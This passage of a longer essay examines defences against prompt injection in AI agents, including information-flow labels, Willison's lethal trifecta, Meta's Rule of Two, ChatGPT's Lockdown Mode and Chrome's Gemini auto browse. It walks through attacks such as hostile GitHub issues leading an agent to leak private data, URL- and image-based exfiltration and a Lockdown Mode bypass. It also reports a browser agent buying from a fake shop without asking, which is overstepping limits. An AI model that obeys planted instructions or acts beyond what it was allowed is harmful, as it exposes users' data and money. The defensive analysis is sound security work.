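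Web pages are harder to label, because one page can mix a shop's own text, customers' reviews and the user's saved card details. SPIDES relies on website operators to mark each part in the page's code, and on users to list the sites whose operators they trust. Zverev and colleagues compare these marks to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. They also note that if a user leaves a site off the list, SPIDES treats the private data on it as public. Their own test sites had correct marks throughout.

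FIDES and Prudentia also assume that each tool works as described and labels its results correctly. The labelling bug in CaMeL's released code shows how that can go wrong. The assumption is weakest for the command line, the main tool of coding agents, because one command can start other programs, read any number of files and contact other computers.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors what each command does instead of trying to predict it. It runs the command in isolation, records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back file changes until the command has finished and the labels have passed the check. It has to check network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone.

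They tested this in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with an agent that may do anything but needs approval for each call it can't show to be safe.

| | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Office and research tasks, without labels | 6.7 | 96.1% |
| Office and research tasks, with labels | 1.2 | 88.2% |
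| Terminal-Bench, without labels | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, with labels | 0.4 | 67.8% |

These savings are large enough for a user to notice, unlike those on AgentDojo. They support the claim that labels increase autonomy, although completed work falls by 8 to 10 points. However, these tests treat the package repositories from which programmers download software as trusted, even though strangers can publish to many of them.

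FLOWSH, SPIDES and Prudentia also assume that the user approves every honest action and refuses every hostile one, which is plainly too generous. Fewer questions should help people pay attention. In 39 of 45 attacks on FLOWSH, the first question the user would have seen was about the attack itself, so no earlier harmless requests would have dulled their attention. Labels could also make each question more informative, for example by naming the people who would see a document for the first time. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has yet verified whether such information improves people's decisions.

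Microsoft has released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. GitHub's command-line assistant includes an experimental version that users have to switch on and that does not yet cover every tool.

How much an agent can do without human approval depends heavily on the data it handles. Without approvals, Kim and colleagues' agent completed all 24 runs of the office and research tasks that used only trusted data, or untrusted data with nothing private. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and private data, a combination that an email assistant nearly always handles. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27, asking a person about two and a half questions per run.

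## The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's rule from June 2025 is that an attacker can make an agent leak data if the agent has private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, which he calls the lethal trifecta. The rule is much cruder than FIDES, which needs software that labels every piece of data an agent handles, but anyone can apply it by looking at what an agent is connected to.

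To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs private data the agent can access, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to receive the data. If a developer removes any one of these, the theft fails even when the model follows the planted instructions. Willison therefore advises developers to make sure that at least one is missing.

### What each removal costs an email assistant

An email assistant normally has all three parts of the trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's rule, describes the ways to remove one.

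The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It would then miss delivery notices and messages from new customers, which are much of what people want help with. Some hostile text would still get in through forwarded threads and hijacked accounts.

Removing the private data makes the agent even less useful. Meta's version runs in a test environment with no real mailbox, so it can't do the job. A milder version might have access only to the message it is answering and a page of public information. That could work for a museum's enquiries desk, where the sender already knows everything in the message, but not for a personal assistant.

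The third option restricts sending. The assistant can still search the whole mailbox, summarise it and draft replies, but it can send a message only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his blog, Willison considers the outbound channel by far the easiest part to restrict without making a system much less useful. Sending is usually a small part of the work, and software can check a recipient against a list far more easily than it can search a mailbox for hidden instructions.

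It is hard to find every channel through which an agent can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the mail program requested the image, and the request could carry private data to an attacker. A rule that allows messages to trusted recipients therefore also has to control what the messages contain.

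### Closing one channel with a fixed rule

Claude's tool for reading web pages has the same problem, because the address it requests can carry stolen text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, explains that Claude may not construct addresses itself. Software allows requests only to addresses that have already appeared, such as those the user typed or a search returned. An address with stolen text added to the end is new, so the software refuses it.

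The address rule limits Claude only slightly. Claude can still open search results, but it can't guess the address of the next page in a numbered archive. Anthropic warned of "residual risk" and let developers limit the tool to a list of approved sites. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had found a gap in the address rule and that Anthropic had closed it.

A fixed rule can therefore have gaps, but it is easier to repair than a filter because rewording an attack can't reopen a gap the developer has closed.

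Lists of approved sites can have gaps too. Salesforce let its agent's answers load images only from approved addresses, but the registration of one address had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed sites, but the list included Anthropic's file service, where an attacker could also have an account. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts outbound requests more broadly.

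### The GitHub connector

GitHub's connector alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories, and the connector is a program that lets an agent use a person's GitHub account. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by the security firm Invariant Labs, describes the attack. GitHub lets anyone post a problem report on a public repository, so a stranger posts one that contains instructions. The owner then asks an agent to look at the open reports. In the demonstration, the agent read the owner's private repositories and published information from them in the public one, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

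The connector's code had no bug, and nobody had tampered with its tools. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching the connector, because the danger came from what the agent could do with legitimate tools. The demonstration used Claude's desktop app, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does.

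The firm proposed a rule that would limit an agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration could not have opened a private repository after opening the public one, so it would have had no private data to leak. The rule would also stop a programmer from asking an agent to update two related projects together. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub later developed are more flexible because they let an agent read both repositories and restrict only what it does afterwards.

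GitHub's measures each remove part of the combination. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would look for passwords and access keys in tool calls involving public repositories and stop them from leaking. This limits what the agent can send out, but it would not have caught the salary. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional setting that hides text in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. This removes most of the untrusted content, but the owner often wants the agent to read strangers' problem reports. The connector also has a read-only mode, which works for summaries but not for bug fixes.

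### When users connect the tools themselves

Few connectors supply everything an attacker needs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 MCP connectors with 12,230 tools between them, and confirmed that 370 connectors had at least one tool that could help an attacker steal data. Of these 370, 121 could only bring in outside content, 149 could only read private data, 89 could only send data out, and just two could do all three.

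One connector from each of the three large groups is enough to complete the trifecta, and there are about 1.6 million ways to choose such a set. Someone who reviewed each connector separately would find little to worry about. A vendor can close a channel in its own product but can't control what else a user has connected, which is why Willison says vendors can't protect people who mix tools.

Users may also misjudge what they have connected to an agent. Many companies automatically turn emails to customer support into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. A programmer might think of Jira as an internal system, even though anyone can add text to it by emailing support. In August 2025, the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a hostile ticket created this way could get the coding tool Cursor to leak an access key. Cursor replied that users should review each connector and use only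 those that access trusted content. To follow that advice, the programmer would have to know how every ticket got into Jira.

### What the Rule of Two adds

Willison's rule covers only the theft of data. An assistant with no outbound channel could still obey a planted instruction to empty the inbox. Meta's Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, therefore widens two of the three conditions. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

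- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file, making a payment or editing a database. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation", which the automatic checks in Claude Code's auto mode might one day provide.

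Meta modeled its rule on one from the team behind Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, Chromium's programmers have had to avoid writing code that combines all three of untrustworthy inputs, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privilege. Developers cannot make an agent's model safe by switching programming languages, so Meta's version has to restrict what the agent reads and does.

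An agent that follows the Rule of Two always avoids the trifecta, because Meta's broader conditions include private data and outbound channels. But an agent can avoid the trifecta and still break Meta's rule. For example, an assistant that can read and delete email but can't send anything would need approval before deleting mail.

The definition is somewhat unclear about what counts as state. A commentary that shares the post's title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether it includes the agent's own internal state. The SpAIware attack, which worked through ChatGPT's long-term memory, suggests that it should. If an agent can write to its memory freely, an injection from one session may carry over into later ones.

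### Meta's three examples

Meta describes three imaginary agents, each with a different property restricted.

| Agent | What it needs | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's personal details | Actions and requests. The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses that came from trusted sources. |
| Research browser | Web pages, and the freedom to fill in forms and contact any site | Private data. The browser starts without the user's logins, and the agent learns little beyond the request itself. |
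| Internal coder | Company systems and the power to change them | Untrusted content. Software filters data by who wrote it, and people review anything it blocks by mistake. |

The travel assistant can still make bookings and request web pages. Meta treats a property as removed once some control limits it, so the rule is only as strong as that control. If the control is a person, the number of properties matters little, because an email assistant whose user checks every draft could count as having two properties, or as having all three under supervision, with the same safeguard either way. Meta says that its framework reduces the severity of risks "deterministically", but that can be true only where software enforces the limit. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

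Of the three, the research browser has the most convincing restriction, because a browser that is not logged in to anything has no accounts to misuse. OpenAI offered something similar in October 2025 with the "logged out mode" of its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The user's request is still exposed, however. Someone who asks for a divorce lawyer near their home has given the agent private information that a hostile page could collect. Meta would have the agent tell users how their data might be shared.

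Meta's internal coder is the most autonomous of the three and could do the most damage. Its safety depends on knowing who wrote each piece of data, so it shares the main weakness of FIDES's labels. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. A coder that reads only trusted data can still delete the wrong database. The rule also would not restrain an AI with harmful goals of its own, which was the main worry in the debate over Karnofsky's proposal.

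### Whether two properties are safe

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on the same blog, called the rule the best practical advice then available. He soon added the objection that Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm without access to anything private. He wrote that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

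Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the condition about sensitive access covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that access, such as one in a sealed test environment, can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

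The reply answers the objection partly by definition. If every system where an agent could do serious damage counts as sensitive, then an agent without sensitive access can't do serious damage. The developer still has to decide which systems those are, and the three conditions don't help with that.

Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the user, but the research browser can harm other people because it can fill in forms on any site. A planted instruction could make it post abuse or file a false complaint about a stranger without affecting anything the user cares about. Meta lists spam among the problems the rule does not address.

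An agent that reads untrusted content and private data can still mislead its user, even if it can't act. Neither Willison's rule nor Meta's would block the false bank details in a summarised email. Meta classes misinformation in an answer as a less serious outcome of prompt injection, which is fair for most summaries but not for one that leads to a large payment.

### Changing the combination during a task

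An agent may need all three properties over the course of a task without needing them all at once. Meta's example is an agent that starts by browsing the internet with no access to internal systems. It later gains that access and loses the ability to communicate, and it cannot switch back.

The direction of the switch matters because the agent's context keeps whatever it has read. A planted instruction may still be in the context after the switch, so the agent must not be able to send out what it finds. By Meta's definition, it should not be able to change anything either, so disabling communication is not enough if the agent can still edit the company's database.

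In a blog post, Duffield describes a similar agent with a research phase and an execution phase. The agent can search the web freely until it is about to query production data, the live data that a business runs on. The software then removes its web access, and a person must review the agent's context and give approval before it can search again.

This resembles FIDES, where the agent loses permissions after it opens untrusted text, but the switch is much simpler to build because nobody has to label individual pieces of data. It is also less precise, because an agent loses all web access after looking up even one harmless figure in the database.

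Meta suggests building such checks into MCP. Each tool call would declare which properties it involves, and software would allow it, block it or ask for approval. This would help people who connect tools themselves, but the declarations would have to be accurate. The developer of a Jira connector can't know whether a company feeds its customers' emails into Jira.

### What the rules mean for autonomy

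In September 2025, Bowley argued in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that fully autonomous agents are not safe to build until someone learns to contain the trifecta, which may never happen. The jobs that companies most want to automate tend to need all three parts of the trifecta at once. A finance assistant reads invoices, checks suppliers' websites and pays suppliers. A support agent reads customers' emails, looks up answers online and issues refunds.

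Bowley's safer versions stop before the last step. The finance assistant drafts payments for a person to approve, and the support agent only suggests refunds. Both are close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool.

The rules limit which powers an agent may combine, but not how long it works or how many decisions it makes. Meta designed the internal coder to operate at scale with as little human intervention as possible, and the research browser can change its plan after every page. Of the four measures of how tool-like a product is, the rules mainly restrict reach, and they require a person's approval only when reach can't be restricted enough.

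Software can take over some of Bowley's approvals. A company could let its finance assistant pay only existing suppliers, into the accounts on file, and only for amounts that match an order. A hostile invoice then couldn't redirect the money, and the assistant could pay routine bills without a person's approval. A person would still need to approve new suppliers and changes to bank details.

That works because a payment has a few fields that software can compare with records. A reply to a stranger's email is harder to check because it has no such fields, and a private detail may be hidden anywhere in its wording. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and it is studying whether other AI systems could supervise them. An assistant that answers strangers overnight with access to the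 user's whole mailbox is one such use. Bowley's conclusion holds for that assistant, at least until an automatic check proves reliable enough to replace human approval.

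## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off most of the features an attacker could use to extract a user's data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI said it is meant for a "small set" of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

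Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT before the last step of a job, at about the same point where Bowley's safer assistants stop. On a personal account, ChatGPT generally loses live access to the mailbox and can't add anything to an outside to-do app. For the to-do list request, the user therefore pastes Julia's email into the chat, ChatGPT lists the action items, and the user copies them onto the list. Lockdown Mode doesn't change the model, but it brings the product close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool.

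### What the mode turns off

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the restrictions. The table pairs each one with the outbound channel it closes.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How it could carry data out |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | The address of a requested page can contain private text |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT doesn't fetch them, and may show no images in ordinary answers | Loading an image sends a request to the site that hosts it |
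| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can upload them | The request for a file also has an address |
| Deep research, which reads many sources to write a report | Off | It makes many searches and page requests without supervision |
| Agent mode, which operates websites for the user | Off | It can type private data into a form |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't allow it | Running code can send data to any site it can reach |
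| Changes made through connected apps | Blocked on personal accounts where they conflict with the mode's protections | An attacker may be able to see a posted comment or a shared file |

The restrictions in the first three rows all stop leaks through web addresses, the channel that Anthropic's rule for Claude also restricts. Without them, ChatGPT might leak data by requesting a web address in the background, where the user wouldn't notice.

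ChatGPT normally asks for the user's consent when code in Canvas tries to contact an outside site. Lockdown Mode blocks the connection and removes the option to consent, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the user to click "allow".

OpenAI could perhaps have kept a weaker version of deep research that read only stored pages, but it says it disables some features entirely because it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. Image generation, file uploads, memory and conversation sharing stay available.

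### Why ChatGPT can still read stored pages

A stored page can contain a planted instruction, just as a live one can. But OpenAI keeps the stored copy on its own network, so ChatGPT can open it without sending a request to the person who wrote the page.

Suppose an executive uploads a confidential merger agreement and asks ChatGPT to compare it with similar deals. One of the stored web pages it reads contains an instruction to send the names of the two companies to an outside address. The model may try to follow the instruction, but Lockdown Mode prevents it from making the request. If the page instead gives a false price for an earlier deal, Lockdown Mode does not stop that price from appearing in the comparison, so the executive still has to check the answer.

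Users also lose access to some of the web. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which describes the same kind of search, stored pages may be out of date. New or little-visited pages may be missing, and pages that require a login often are. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any page by a certain time, and the results may not show when it stored the page. The search therefore suits background reading better than checking today's share price. When a page is missing, OpenAI suggests pasting in the text or uploading the file. This brings in untrusted content by another route, but the outbound channels stay closed.

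### Sources and sinks

This choice follows from source-and-sink analysis, which OpenAI borrowed from conventional software security. An attacker needs both a source, such as a web page, and a sink, such as the ability to follow a link, so a developer can stop the attack by removing either one.

Lockdown Mode leaves most sources open and removes sinks. Sources are hard to police because almost any text could be hostile. OpenAI builds most of the sinks itself, so it can list them and turn them off. This removes the outbound channel from the lethal trifecta. Willison (2026) thought the mode looked "really good", particularly because it doesn't rely on an AI system, which an attacker might also fool, to judge whether a request is safe.

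Connected apps are harder to classify because one app can be both a source and a sink. Companies with managed accounts need some of these apps, so Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them. An administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

OpenAI advises administrators to ask who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk than writing to it, although reading can bring in private data that an attacker wants. Writing is acceptable, with caution, if only trusted people can see the result. OpenAI recommends against writing anything that would be widely visible or if it is unclear who could see it, and against using untrusted apps at all. So an administrator might let ChatGPT add items to an employee's private to-do list but not post comments on a public GitHub project.

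The advice resembles FIDES's rule that an agent may send data to people who can already read it. But FIDES uses software to check who can read each piece of data before each tool call, while an administrator using Lockdown Mode decides once for every future use of an action and could easily overlook a guest with access to a company channel.

### Safe Url, the default protection

People who leave Lockdown Mode off still have a check that OpenAI calls Safe Url. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something from a conversation, Safe Url either asks the user or blocks the request. If it blocks the request, it tells the agent to try something else.

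OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works for web addresses. A separate program, a crawler, records the addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to anyone's conversations, so the addresses it records are unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. Before ChatGPT opens an address on its own, software looks for an exact match in this record. The address of a published news article will probably match, but it will not if the title of a user's document has been added to the end. The user may then see a warning that the link could contain information from the conversation.

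OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but found two problems. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route a request through one of them. A strict list would also interrupt users with many false alarms.

Anthropic solves the same problem by letting Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Claude can therefore open a page published an hour ago if a search returns it, while ChatGPT may have to ask because the crawler hasn't found the page yet. But ChatGPT can open a well-known public page that nobody has mentioned.

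Neither rule stops every leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, calls Safe Url a significant improvement but notes that an agent can still reveal small amounts of information through its choice of public pages. The researcher reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same problem in its Bing chatbot that May, and OpenAI added its first protection in December. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked that protection for a time, because a check works only in the features where developers apply it.

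Lockdown Mode has had a similar gap. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let data out even when the mode was on, and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September.

### Where the protection ends

On personal accounts, a user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The executive comparing merger agreements might do this to get a current share price. This reopens the outbound channels while the chat still contains the uploaded agreement and any instructions the model read on a stored page, leaving only the model's training and the default checks to prevent a leak. Meta's rule for switching permissions during a task would require a new session first. Managed accounts are stricter because a workspace owner has to remove someone from the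 Lockdown Mode role to restore the blocked features.

An attack might also work through memory. Lockdown Mode doesn't change how memory works, so an instruction that ChatGPT saved during a protected chat might take effect in a later, unprotected one. The SpAIware attack used that kind of delay.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network settings, including a list of approved sites. Someone who has locked down ChatGPT can still run Codex with internet access, even though a programmer's files often include passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's Developer Mode, and vice versa.

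### The "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label at the same time as Lockdown Mode to warn users who keep using certain riskier features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. A developer who gives Codex internet access, for example, sees the label next to an explanation of what will change and when such access is appropriate.

The label also has legal implications. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that the company offers these features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties, and that people should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risk.

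OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. Two months before the launch, however, it said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The two positions are compatible if "sufficiently" means that successful attacks have become rare, but OpenAI doesn't specify how rare in either the launch post or the help page.

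The plan covers the labels, not Lockdown Mode. A low average attack rate may be good enough for someone planning a holiday, but an executive targeted by attackers would still have reason to want a fixed rule after the label was gone.

### Who gives up the agent

Lockdown Mode can be taken as evidence that strong security requires giving up the agent. OpenAI turned off agent mode and deep research for its most cautious customers, even though it had good commercial reasons to keep them available. Willison also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker. He is supported by OpenAI's own statement that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of the labelled features.

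The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. OpenAI couldn't guarantee the safety of an agent that operates arbitrary websites, but managed accounts in Lockdown Mode can still take some actions through approved apps. FIDES and CaMeL allow other actions by tracking where data came from. Lockdown Mode's broad restrictions were easier to build than finer controls, but they disabled more of the agent's features than finer controls might have.

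The other reading is that OpenAI thought only a minority needed this much protection. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and described the loss of features as worthwhile for people at higher risk. His comments are about who needs the mode, so they don't tell us how many people want it. Because it is off by default, many people who would benefit may never have heard of it, and there are no public figures on how many have turned it on or kept it on.

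When Lockdown Mode arrived in February 2026, most subscribers would have lost very little by turning off agent mode. The Information reported that ChatGPT Agent peaked at four million weekly users, about 11% of paying users, around its launch in July 2025. Within months the number had fallen below one million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. Many people didn't know what to use it for or that it existed, and concerns about speed, reliability and security also discouraged use.

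That has become less true. The Next Web (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's estimate, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, had about 10 million weekly users combined by July 2026. This growth means that users give up more when they turn on a setting that removes agents, though it doesn't show that they weighed the security risk and accepted it.

OpenAI has kept adding agents for the large organisations that got Lockdown Mode first. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe coding tasks that continue in the cloud while the user's computer is asleep, and team tasks that run on a schedule and post updates to Slack. Administrators control what these tasks can access. Unless they coordinate those controls with Lockdown Mode, an executive's chats could be locked down while a colleague's scheduled task reads the same confidential files and posts what it finds.

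## Gemini's browsing agent in Chrome

Chrome has a built-in agent of the kind that OpenAI turns off in Lockdown Mode. The feature, called auto browse, lets Google's Gemini model scroll, click and type in a tab in the user's own browser. Tabriz announced it in January 2026 in *The new era of browsing*, using the example of shopping for a themed party. Gemini identifies the items in a photo, finds similar ones within a budget, adds them to a cart and applies discount codes.

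An agent is hard to protect in a browser. Auto browse can open sites where the user is already signed in, so a hijacked agent could act in the user's name without stealing a password. It also reads pages that come from shops, advertisers, reviewers and anyone else who can post online.

Browsers normally keep one website from reading or changing another, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the bank account page open in the next. This rule, the same-origin policy, restricts the code on web pages, but a person can still copy text from one site to another, and the browser treats the agent much like that person.

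Data can therefore cross between sites even when nobody is attacking. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a page and type the summary into a text box on that page. If the page displays part of another site in a frame, the agent may include text from the frame in its summary, and the first site receives data that its own code could not have read.

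### Buying a T-shirt

Parker (2025) described Google's design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* in December, the month before the launch, using the example of an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose the user asks for three plain shirts for under $60, and someone has planted an instruction in a customer review on the shop's website.

Chrome first limits where the agent can go. Its Agent Origin Sets are two lists of websites for each session. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but it can also click and type on sites on the second. A page of size charts might belong on the first list and the shop on the second. If the shop's page loads an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site, that site is on neither list, so Chrome doesn't show the advertisement to the model. The review is part of the shop's own page, so the planner reads it.

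If the review contains an instruction to fetch a password-reset link from the user's mailbox, the planner may propose opening the mail site. A gating function then compares that site with the user's request. Buying shirts doesn't require a mailbox, so the function should block the site.

A different review might tell the agent to add a $200 gift card to the cart, which it can do without visiting another site. The defense here is the User Alignment Critic, a second model built with Gemini. Before Chrome carries out an action, the critic receives a description of it and judges whether it serves the user's goal. Adding a gift card doesn't, so the critic should veto the action and send feedback to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user. The critic doesn't see the page, so the review's text can't reach it directly.

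A classifier also scans every page for prompt injection while the planner works and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make the model favour the user's instructions over a page's.

When the shirts are in the cart, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase. It also asks before it opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password or sends a message.

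### Fixed rules and model judgments

Parker describes the design as a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defenses. Several safeguards combine both, with ordinary software enforcing a model's decision.

| Safeguard | What software enforces | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | The agent stays on approved sites | Whether a new site is relevant to the task |
| User Alignment Critic | The critic gets no raw page text, and its veto stops the action | Whether the action serves the user's goal |
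| Addresses the planner writes | Chrome allows only known, public ones | Nothing |
| Sensitive sites | Chrome checks a list and asks the user | Nothing |
| Saved passwords | The model has no direct access to them | Nothing that Google mentions |
| Purchases, messages and similar actions | Some fixed checks, which Google doesn't list | Whether an action is serious enough to need the user |
| Injection classifier | A positive result blocks the action | Whether the page is trying to manipulate the agent |

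The first row matters most because a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new site to the lists. The lists look like a fixed boundary, but they are only as reliable as that model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that Google has not made clear how the system determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input. This gating function doesn't read web pages, but it judges proposals from a planner that has read them.

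The rule on addresses is firmer, and it closes the same channel as OpenAI's Safe Url.

Google has made both weaker and stronger claims about the confirmations. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or message. Berschadski told business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker's wording fits the design better, because the agent won't pause for a purchase that its classifier fails to recognise.

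### What the critic takes from CaMeL

Parker credits the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for the critic. Chrome borrows the idea that a model with authority over actions should not read untrusted text. However, its isolated model can only approve or reject steps chosen by the model that reads the pages, whereas CaMeL's isolated model writes the program.

With this design, Google gives up CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text cannot add a step, so a hostile review can add any step that the critic, the site lists and the other checks let through. In return, the agent can react to a sold-out size or an unexpected login page, which a program written in advance often can't do. CaMeL's heavy losses on computer-screen tasks suggest that this was a practical choice.

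The critic's limited input protects it but also restricts what it can detect. If the review leads the planner to choose a $19 shirt from a dishonest seller as the best option, adding that shirt to the cart serves the user's stated goal. The critic would need information about the seller to reject the action.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers asked Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Each action matched the request, so a critic that checks only whether actions match the request might have approved them all. Chrome hands control to the user at the payment step, which would give them a chance to notice the fake shop, and it also scans pages for ordinary scams.

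Describing a click to the critic is also difficult. "Click the button at this position" gives the critic almost no information. "Click the button labelled Continue" gives it more, but whoever wrote the page chose the label, so a dishonest shop could presumably put a harmless name on a button that makes an expensive purchase. Parker says the critic sees only "metadata" and no "unfiltered" untrusted content, but doesn't specify what the metadata includes.

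### Attacks that stay within the approved sites

The site lists limit where stolen data can go, but the agent can still send anything it reads to any site where it may type. If the user asks Gemini to reorder a shirt from an emailed receipt, the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the shop. A malicious instruction in a product review could then lead it to paste a private email into the shop's public question form. The approved sites contain all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so only the critic, the classifier or the user could stop the leak.

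Wang and colleagues built a stricter defense, SOPGuard, which asks the user before an agent writes data from one site into another. It eliminated such transfers on their benchmark. But when Zverev and colleagues tested it against attacks both across sites and within a single site, 53% to 73% succeeded, depending on the model. The test used the same worst-case attacker as their test of SPIDES, and SOPGuard has no critic and no special check on purchases, so these figures are not an estimate for Chrome, but they do show that many attacks can get past a defense based only on boundaries between sites.

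Those boundaries can also be in the wrong place. Many sites run code from advertisers and other outside companies, and this code can add content to the site's page. Chrome then treats that content as the site's own, so hiding frames doesn't remove it. Iqbal studied 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser's standard records listed the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that outside parties had created.

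Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT relies on the site owner being honest, so it would not have helped with the fake Walmart site.

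### No published success rates

Google has tested auto browse with automated attacks from malicious websites, and Parker says the attack success rate guides engineering changes. Neither Parker's post nor Berschadski's includes that rate or the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the critic stops an attack, how often it vetoes something the user wanted, or whether the added safety measures make the agent much less useful.

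The best independent evidence comes from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, including Chrome just after auto browse arrived. When they asked Gemini to do what a page instructed, it refused. They were looking for structural weaknesses in the browsers and did not attempt a sophisticated injection, so the refusal is only weak evidence that Gemini would resist a determined attacker.

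They also found that Gemini could read frames from other sites and take actions on pages. An attacker with a working injection could combine those abilities to steal data from one site through another, as the researchers demonstrated on OpenAI's Atlas. Gemini may have been able to read those frames because a feature was unfinished. Parker had disclosed that the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Eight months later, Berschadski described a limit to relevant sites but didn't mention a separate read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has added one.

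Gemini also carried information from one tab's conversation into another. A phishing page could leave a false phone number for the user's bank in the chat history, and Gemini might repeat it when the user later asks how to call the bank. This attack works without a planted instruction or a forbidden site.

Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the design. According to The Hacker News (2025), qualifying attacks include carrying out rogue actions without confirmation and stealing sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to object. Under these terms, the user's approval is itself a security boundary. An attack that tricks the user into approving a hostile action might not qualify unless it also bypassed another safeguard.

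### More approvals and longer tasks

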